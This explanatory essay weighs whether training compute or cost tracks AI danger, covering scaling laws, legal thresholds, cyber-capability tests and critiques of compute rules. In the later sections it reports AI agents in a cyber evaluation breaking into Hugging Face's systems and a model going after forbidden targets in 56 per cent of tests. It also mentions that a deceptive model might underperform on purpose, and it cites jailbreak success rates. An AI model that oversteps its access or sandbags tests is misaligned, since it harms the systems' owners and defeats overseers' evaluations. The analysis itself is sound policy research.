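# Whether training compute or training cost is a meaningful proxy for how dangerous an AI model is

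## What training compute, training cost and danger mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some laws use it to select models for closer scrutiny. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Defenders of these thresholds say that models trained with more compute can generally do more, including more harmful things. Critics reply that the size of a training run and the danger of the model are separate matters, and that a small run on the wrong data could produce a more dangerous model than a giant run on ordinary text.

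### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to compute a prediction from data. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

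For large language models, which learn from text, there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustment takes about four more, because the computer has to trace the error back through the model and do two calculations at each layer, one for how the error depends on that layer's parameters and one for how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer before. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count should include only those in use.

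By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little below the European threshold and well below the American ones.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one of the fullest defences of compute as a regulatory tool, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 processor. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Speed affects how long training takes but not the total FLOP, which is the same whether a developer uses a thousand chips for half a year or ten thousand for eighteen days.

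There is less agreement about which stages of training to count. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general data (pre-training). They then refine it by fine-tuning on smaller chosen datasets and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is rewarded for the attempts that go well. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the known statistical laws relating compute to performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also note that other companies fine-tune a published model so many times that nobody could keep the total up to date. European and Californian rules include the later stages.

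Avoiding endless re-counting is a good practical reason to leave out refinements made after pre-training. Their small share of compute is a weaker reason, because the same paper reports estimates that they can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If so, they can matter a good deal to what the model can do, and leaving them out makes the number tidier but less informative. The percentages also describe practice only up to 2024, and the omitted share would be large for a developer that put much of its compute into reinforcement learning.

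### Training cost

Training cost can refer to at least two sums of money. One is the price of chip time for the final training run. The other also includes staff, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments, and can be much larger. The conversion below covers only the final run.

An H100, a widely rented Nvidia processor, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs roughly $140 million, and a run of 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times smaller, costs roughly $140,000.

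Two dollars per chip-hour is now too low. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour on 16 October 2026, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53, from a sample of 36 listings. The gap is unsurprising because large customers negotiate, and completed rentals are the better guide to what a big training run would cost.

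| Training compute | H100 hours | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (the 70-billion-parameter example) | 4.4 million | $9 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $190 million | $245 million |

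These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they show who can afford training runs of different sizes. A university laboratory or a wealthy individual could pay for 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP requires the budget of a large company, a government or a very well-funded start-up.

The columns also show why dollars and FLOP are not interchangeable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the cost of the same 10^26 FLOP training run would have risen from about $118 million to about $163 million, but the resulting model would have been just as dangerous. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's interim chief executive, companies renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed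 to pay up to twice their original rate. Heim and Koessler count training compute's correlation with cost among its merits, because a rule based on compute then falls mainly on developers with money. That correlation holds at any one moment, but the dollar price of a FLOP changes over a year or two.

### Danger

Danger means the expected severe harm that a model could cause or help people cause, given who can use it and what safeguards it has. "Expected" means that the severity of the harm is weighted by how likely it is. A hazardous capability is a narrower concept than danger. It is an ability that would contribute directly to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

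A model can become more dangerous after its training ends. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and keeps it on a guarded internal network, where a dozen vetted engineers use it to find holes in the company's own products. A year later, someone steals the parameters and posts them online. The model is now far more dangerous, although its training compute and capabilities haven't changed. Because training compute is fixed when training ends, it can't give a regulator a complete measure of danger.

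The dispute over compute is about catastrophic harm. According to Rijo, developers' dangerous-capability tests look for meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, and autonomous action beyond human control. Heim and Koessler write of "large-scale societal harm", a slightly wider category that also includes the failure or bias of a model that millions of people rely on.

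Some people think it is a mistake to focus on catastrophe. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Van der Geest (2025), of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, argues that systems with modest computing needs were doing serious damage in policing, welfare, immigration and employment long before today's large models arrived. Her main example is the Dutch tax agency, which looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that used attributes such as dual nationality and income. The algorithm wrongly flagged people from minorities and low-income families, and the agency demanded money from them. Van der Geest connects the affair with unjust debts, separated families and suicides. She also describes a hypothetical government that screens asylum claims with a small language model and turns people away on reasoning that nobody can inspect.

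The Dutch case shows that small systems can do harm, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophic harm. The algorithm had no remarkable ability, and it hurt people only because a tax agency with the power to collect debts acted on its output. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous because it would give power to a person who had none. Since the two dangers have such different sources, there is no particular reason to expect one measurement to track both.

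Heim and Koessler would leave harms like those in the Dutch case to other laws, and they say most requirements on AI should not depend on training compute. Van der Geest would keep FLOP as one input among several. So they disagree less about how to design rules than the titles of their papers suggest. They still differ on priorities, specifically whether rules built around the largest models draw attention away from systems that already decide who gets a benefit or a job. That is a fair worry about politics, but knowing how strongly compute correlates with catastrophe would not settle it.

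### From capability to harm

For a catastrophe to happen with a model's help, several things have to be true together. The model must have a hazardous capability. Someone who would misuse it must have access, and must intend to. The safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or watching accounts for abuse, must fail. And the defences of the outside world (vaccines, patched software, police work) must fail as well. As a crude formula:

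danger ≈ attempts at misuse × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × added chance of success thanks to the model × harm from a success

Access and intent determine the number of attempted attacks. The third term, uplift, is how much better people do with the model than with other available resources, such as search engines and textbooks. Outside defences make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the harm from those that do. The formula needs adjusting when the model itself is the problem, because a system that pursues aims its developers never intended needs no malicious user. In that case, "intent" refers to the model's own aims, and the safeguards are whatever keeps it contained.

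Training compute affects capability most directly. The case for using it as a proxy depends mainly on whether more compute makes models better at the tasks that matter for weapons or intrusion, which would raise uplift.

Training cost can indirectly restrict or widen access to a model. An expensive model usually runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off. But high cost limits who can build a model without limiting who can use it, and a company that has spent heavily on training may still publish the parameters for anyone to download. Heim and Koessler also expect more capable models to attract more users, which gives more people the chance to misuse them.

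Training compute has almost no effect on how many people want to cause harm, such as by starting an epidemic, though a more capable model may lead some of them to try.

Safeguards complicate the relation between compute and danger, because developers choose them and those with the largest training budgets can generally afford the best. If the law requires stronger safeguards above a certain level of compute, and developers comply, the largest models become less dangerous than they would otherwise have been. A rule that worked would therefore weaken the correlation that justified it. Someone who later found no relation between compute and actual harm could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rule had never been justified.

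Outside defences depend little on how any particular model was developed. They also change over time, so a model that can exploit a certain flaw becomes less dangerous once everyone has repaired it. Heim and Koessler's considerations for where to set a threshold include the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and society's ability to cope with attacks, which a FLOP count does not measure.

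A hypothetical example shows how much the other links can matter. Suppose a thousand people try to misuse each of two models. The larger model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points if they get past its safeguards, but the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts. The smaller model raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, but anyone can download it and remove the safeguards. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.5 for the larger model (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05) and 10 for the smaller (1,000 × 1 × 0.01). The smaller model is therefore twenty times as dangerous if every successful attack does equal harm. But the harm may well differ, and if the larger model enabled attacks a hundred times worse, it would be the more dangerous of the two.

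### Three claims behind the word "proxy"

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. Someone who calls training compute a proxy for danger may be making any of three claims, and it's possible to accept one and reject the others.

**Correlation.** The claim is that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. Testing it requires a good number of models, with an estimate of training compute and a separate measure of danger for each. The result depends heavily on which models are included. A sample that runs from spam filters to the most advanced chatbots will almost certainly show a correlation, because spam filters can't do very much. The twenty largest models of a single year might show none. Dates also matter, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and anything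 else that rose over the same period will appear to move with it. Researchers can't observe expected catastrophe directly, so they mostly rely on tests of hazardous capability, which cover only one of the steps that lead to catastrophe.

Critics sometimes call compute and danger "orthogonal". Strictly, that means uncorrelated, which would contradict the claim that the two are correlated. But people also use the word loosely to mean that either can vary without the other, which is compatible with a correlation. Height and weight, for example, are correlated, even though many short people are heavy.

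Another claim is that there is a **minimum** amount of training compute below which a model cannot be dangerous. A single small model with a serious hazardous capability would refute this, even if every other model fit the claim, and no amount of evidence about large models could establish it. Anyone who makes this claim also has to say whether compute inherited from an earlier model counts, since fine-tuning can start from a very capable model and add almost no compute. The minimum would also need a date, because the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve.

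**A first filter.** Training compute is a sensible way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Because this is a claim about decisions, correlation alone can't settle it. It also depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses, how many harmless ones it catches, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what else a regulator could have measured at the same stage. Heim and Koessler base their case for compute largely on the last point. They concede that capability tests and direct estimates of risk are better proxies, and they call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure, whereas capability tests can't be run until the model exists.

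Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of a thousand models are dangerous. Twenty models lie above a compute line, including eight of the dangerous ones. The correlation claim is true, because two in five of the models above the line are dangerous, against about one in five hundred below it. The minimum claim is false, because two dangerous models lie below the line. How well the line works as a filter depends on how dangerous those two are. If they are no worse than the other eight, the filter works well, because a regulator can find at least 80 per cent of the danger by examining 2 per cent of the models. If one of the two could help start a pandemic and the other nine dangerous models could at most crash some websites, the filter has failed, because it missed most of the danger.

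Heim and Koessler defend the correlation and the filter for general-purpose models such as large language models. They do not defend the minimum, and they say that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. One dangerous small model would therefore refute the minimum but not their position. To argue against the filter on the same grounds, a critic would have to show that the dangerous models it misses are numerous enough, or bad enough, to outweigh what it catches, and that regulators had something better to use at that stage.

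## Why more training compute should mean more danger

The case for expecting danger to rise with training compute has three premises:

1. Models trained with more compute have more general capability, meaning that they do better at a wide range of tasks.
2. General capability includes hazardous capability.
3. Hazardous capability makes a model more dangerous.

If all three premises hold, models trained with more compute will tend to be more dangerous. Each premise describes a tendency with exceptions, so the argument can support a correlation between compute and danger, and perhaps the use of compute as a filter for which models to examine, but it can't establish an amount of compute below which models are safe.

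### How prediction error falls with compute

The evidence for the first premise begins with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's prediction error, called the loss, to the size of its training run. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

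As Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, studies in 2017 and 2020 found that the loss follows power laws. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models of different sizes and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the results to this formula:

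L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the run, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The compute for a training run is about 6ND operations.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph for *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding had made the error worse. The published constants even implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own best model, Chinchilla. The corrected formula is

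L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it puts the best ratio at about 20. The table applies it to four models with that ratio, each trained with a hundred times as much compute as the one above. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean).

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Typical probability |
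|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 | 14.2% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 | 15.3% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56 per cent of the two penalties combined, so the loss falls by less each time, first by 0.40, then by 0.18, then by 0.08.

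The last two rows call for some caution because the formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Schaeffer and Levi's team noticed that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, refitted the formula under three interpretations, and got nearly the same results each time.

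Two models trained with equal compute can have different losses, even with the same data and methods. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.930 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a larger model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could reach the same loss with about 3.7 × 10^24. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers knowingly use the extra compute to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. The FLOP count therefore slightly overstates the smaller model's ability. However, if the developer publishes the model, more people will have a computer that can run it.

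### Why abilities can appear suddenly

A model is dangerous if it can do certain tasks, not because it predicts text well, and performance on tasks changes less regularly with training compute than the loss does.

Part of the irregularity is simple arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake. It completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. For a task of 32 steps, the results are:

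| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress as the model's success rate on each step rose from 80 to 90 per cent, and then a large jump between 95 and 99, even though the underlying skill had improved gradually. This matters for danger because many kinds of serious harm require a long series of steps, and an attack that fails at step 30 may achieve very little.

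Real models do not fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list pairing common words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. By turn 15, however, even the best performer, with 32 billion parameters, had kept the total correct throughout in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell over time, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The larger models in each family kept the total correct for much longer, which gives some support to the first premise, although model size is only one factor in training compute.

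Researchers disagree about how suddenly new abilities really appear. Some reported in 2022 that many abilities "emerge" sharply once models pass a certain size. Others replied in 2023 that these jumps were a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear if testers gave credit for partial success. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes how both sides could be partly right. A model may learn thousands of separate skills, each quite abruptly, while the average over all of them follows a smooth curve. A regulator who knew the curve perfectly would still not know when the model would learn a particular skill, such as writing a working exploit.

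Studies seem to disagree on whether task performance can be predicted. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and that small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found, in 130 experiments, that a simple power law could predict accuracy on twelve common benchmarks directly from training compute. Its forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used to fit it were off by only about two percentage points on average.

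The difference probably lies in what the researchers held constant. The Apple team used one basic design and fixed the mixture of data and the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a similar result for the loss, which corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stay the same. So a developer who repeats a recipe with more compute will probably get a more capable model. FLOP counts are a less reliable way to rank models from different companies, which use different data and methods, and only statistical comparisons across many models can show how well such rankings work. The Apple results also stop at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, some 250 times below the European threshold, and none of the twelve benchmarks tests a hazardous capability.

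### Where hazardous capabilities have appeared

People usually accept the second premise because much dangerous knowledge is ordinary knowledge put to a bad use. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw must first find it, as must an attacker who wants to exploit it. A model that becomes excellent at reading code, planning and using software tools is therefore unlikely to remain hopeless at breaking into computers.

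Cyber attacks provide the clearest evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them in 73 per cent of its attempts.

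The institute also built a harder test called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A network's owner would care much more about the change from no complete takeovers to three than about the average gain of six steps.

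Some of the test's conditions were easy, since the simulated network had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but completing Cooling Tower was new.

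OpenAI, another American developer, reached a similar point with GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sorts models by dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention;
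- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it assembled 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page. This is stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, though OpenAI ran the evaluation and made the designation itself.

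Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". That fits the second premise. At both companies, the new hazardous abilities appeared in leading general-purpose models, not in a narrow hacking program. But neither company publishes total training compute for these models, so the cases show that the most capable models developed these abilities first, not that the models with the largest training runs did. The institute also compared only general-purpose models, so a small specialised model with the same ability could have gone unnoticed.

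Biology offers weaker support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new general-purpose models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Those results don't show that the models could provide such help. The report also calls current abilities "jagged" because leading systems solve some very hard problems but fail at easier ones. A model can therefore be excellent in general and still lack a particular hazardous skill.

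### Safeguards, access and defence

The third premise holds only if other things are equal, and for the most capable models they rarely are. Astra's developer, for example, increased the model's protection along with its ability.

OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In the company's cyber tests, 41 per cent of forbidden requests succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. If real attackers had the same success rates, a successful request to Astra would have to do almost five times as much harm as one to Sol before Astra became the more dangerous model by this route. That is possible, given how much better Astra is at exploiting flaws. Real attackers can also try again, and if every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance, eight attempts would probably produce at least one success. This is one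 reason OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

Access matters at least as much. OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Most people who might want to misuse these abilities can't access them unless someone steals the models or a competitor releases an equivalent without restrictions.

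Defenders can use the same abilities. OpenAI has been disclosing the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, says that such models can strengthen defence as well as speed up attacks. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly people repair their systems. Safeguards hinder defenders as well as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

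A capable model could also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI built a test around the incident, giving models very hard tasks and a possible shortcut through the surrounding security systems, which were off limits. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. A developer's pre-release tests can't settle how a model will behave in the world, but these results suggest that this kind of danger doesn't always rise with ability.

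None of this refutes the third premise. A safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of attempts matters much more when the model can break into a hospital's network than when it can barely write a working program. Greater capability makes every failure in the other protections more harmful, and a regulator can reasonably want to know which models have it.

### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler divide the argument into slightly different steps: training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. More capable models are also used more widely, so a failure can do more harm. But greater capability can make failures rarer, and they say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

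They call compute the most suitable metric at present for a first filter, although other metrics track risk better. Their own ranking, which they call a first pass, sets out the trade-off:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
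| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

These entries are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, though the reasoning behind them is mostly persuasive. Loss would be a better guide than compute, but nobody knows it until the run is under way. Experts can estimate risk in advance, but doing it well takes a lot of work, and there is little historical data to draw on.

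One argument for using training compute is that it is harder to game than a capability test. A company can choose easier benchmarks or train its model to do badly on them without making it less capable, and a sufficiently deceptive model might underperform deliberately. If a company cuts compute to stay below a threshold but keeps the same design and training method, it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. The argument is weaker if the company can switch to a more efficient method. Heim and Koessler regard such improvements as ordinary progress, not evasion, but a regulator trying to catch a certain level of capability will miss the model either way.

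Because compute tracks risk only moderately, they would use it for modest purposes. High compute should bring a model to the government's attention and require its developer to spend money on finding out what it can do. The results should then determine which protections the model needs. A regulator could demand some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. This is sensible, since a cruder measure should have less expensive and more easily reversed consequences.

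They consider compute a crude proxy because all three links in their chain are loose correlations. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and that the errors at each link were unrelated. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. This helps explain how someone can accept every step of the argument and still rate the final correlation as "Medium".

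Heim and Koessler also warned in 2024 that training compute would become a worse proxy if pre-training mattered less to a model's final abilities. That has begun to happen. Bengio and colleagues find that larger pre-training runs still produce better models, but improvements increasingly come from later training and from inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer. The AI Security Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A training FLOP count would leave out inference compute even if it included all the later training.

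Heim and Koessler reply that later improvements raise the abilities of large and small models alike, and sometimes help the large ones more, so they are unlikely to let a small model overtake one trained with many times the compute. This is plausible as a claim about how models rank, but less reassuring about how capable any one model can become. In Sinha's running-total task, DeepSeek's V3 model failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the version trained to reason at length first, managed more than a hundred. That is one narrow task, and other developers can train their models in the same way. But it means that a model can keep its place in the ranking by compute and still acquire abilities that nobody found when they first examined it.

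## The argument that training spend and danger are unrelated

Critics of compute thresholds object that the size of a training run measures how much training a model received but not what it learned. Some treat size as unrelated to danger, which is much harder to defend.

### Newsom's veto

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. It would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

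He objected to the bill's focus on size. Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

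These objections point towards different laws. A rule about use could deal with a modest model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat. It would do little about a small model that helps someone design a pathogen, because that person won't tell the regulator what the model is for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce limits on the use of a dangerous system once it exists, so the rules have to apply to its development.

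Newsom listed "sensitive data" among facts about deployment, so he probably meant data that a system handles, such as medical records. The argument about training spend needs a different meaning, so from here on the phrase refers only to training data that give a model a hazardous capability it would otherwise lack, such as some data on dangerous pathogens.

Newsom named no dangerous small model and did not say how common such models might become. His point about them is also an odd reason for a veto, since the obvious remedy is to extend the law to some small models. He did say that California needed safety rules, and he convened experts to advise on them. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts agreed regulators should consider factors besides size, such as risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint".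 Regulators could do so and still keep compute as one criterion.

### Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had published the fullest technical version of the argument two months before the veto, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that a FLOP count measures operations, not results. If two developers use the same amount of compute, but only one trains its model to behave safely, a compute threshold puts both models in the same risk class.

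Hooker also collects cases of small models beating big ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are by parameter count, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22 times as many tokens. The differences in compute may therefore be much smaller than the differences in size, although Hooker is right that better data and methods can replace some compute.

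Hooker's most interesting example concerns content that users supply after training. Some models can read whole books in a single request, so a user could paste in sensitive biological data that the developer never included. She thinks this could make the FLOP count irrelevant, but that goes too far, because the model still has to understand what it reads. General ability, which tends to rise with compute, affects how well it can use the material, so a restricted laboratory report would probably be more useful to someone with a leading model than to someone with a weak one.

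Hooker doesn't claim that compute and danger are unrelated. She accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more rare material, which can include private information, but she adds that both problems also appear in models far below the legal compute thresholds. She also reports that coding performance has followed a fairly predictable power law across ten orders of magnitude of compute. This weakens the case for citing her essay to dismiss compute as a guide to cyber risk, since attackers need to be good with code.

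She proposes examining roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures that could include compute. Regulators could compare biological models with other biological models. Heim and Koessler also want research on combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much regulators can rely on compute.

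### How strong the claims are

Several companies have made similar arguments, and all of them had a commercial interest in the outcome. In a position paper on the European Union's AI Act, Google (2023) wrote that a model's size or popularity "does not predict its level of risk". This is close to saying that size and risk are uncorrelated, because a quantity correlated with risk helps to predict it.

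*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the language model developer Cohere, makes the more cautious claim that more training compute "does not necessarily equate to increased risk". That could be true even if compute and risk were very strongly correlated.

In *SB 1047*, an interview published by the investment firm a16z, which opposed the bill, Anjney Midha compares training FLOP to the steel or electricity used to make a car, which reveals little about what the car can do. Nobody can work out a car's top speed from its weight in steel, but that weight is a rough guide to how much damage a vehicle can do. A lorry, for example, contains more steel than a moped and does more damage when it hits someone.

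More recent critics often base their argument on improved methods instead. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, warns that compute thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk" as techniques change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still relies on Hooker, and points to ways of getting more ability without a large new training run, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that compression and other techniques have given much smaller models abilities once limited to the leading systems. These changes suggest that the compute needed for a given ability is falling, whereas the argument about what a model learns would still apply if methods stopped improving.

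### From content to danger

The argument has three premises:

1. Danger depends on what a model learns, and so on the content of its training data.
2. Training spend measures the quantity of training, not its content.
3. Some content is so hazardous that a small run on it produces a more dangerous model than a large run without it.

Training spend therefore does not determine danger. If a cheap model can be more dangerous than an expensive one, nobody can rank models by danger from training spend alone.

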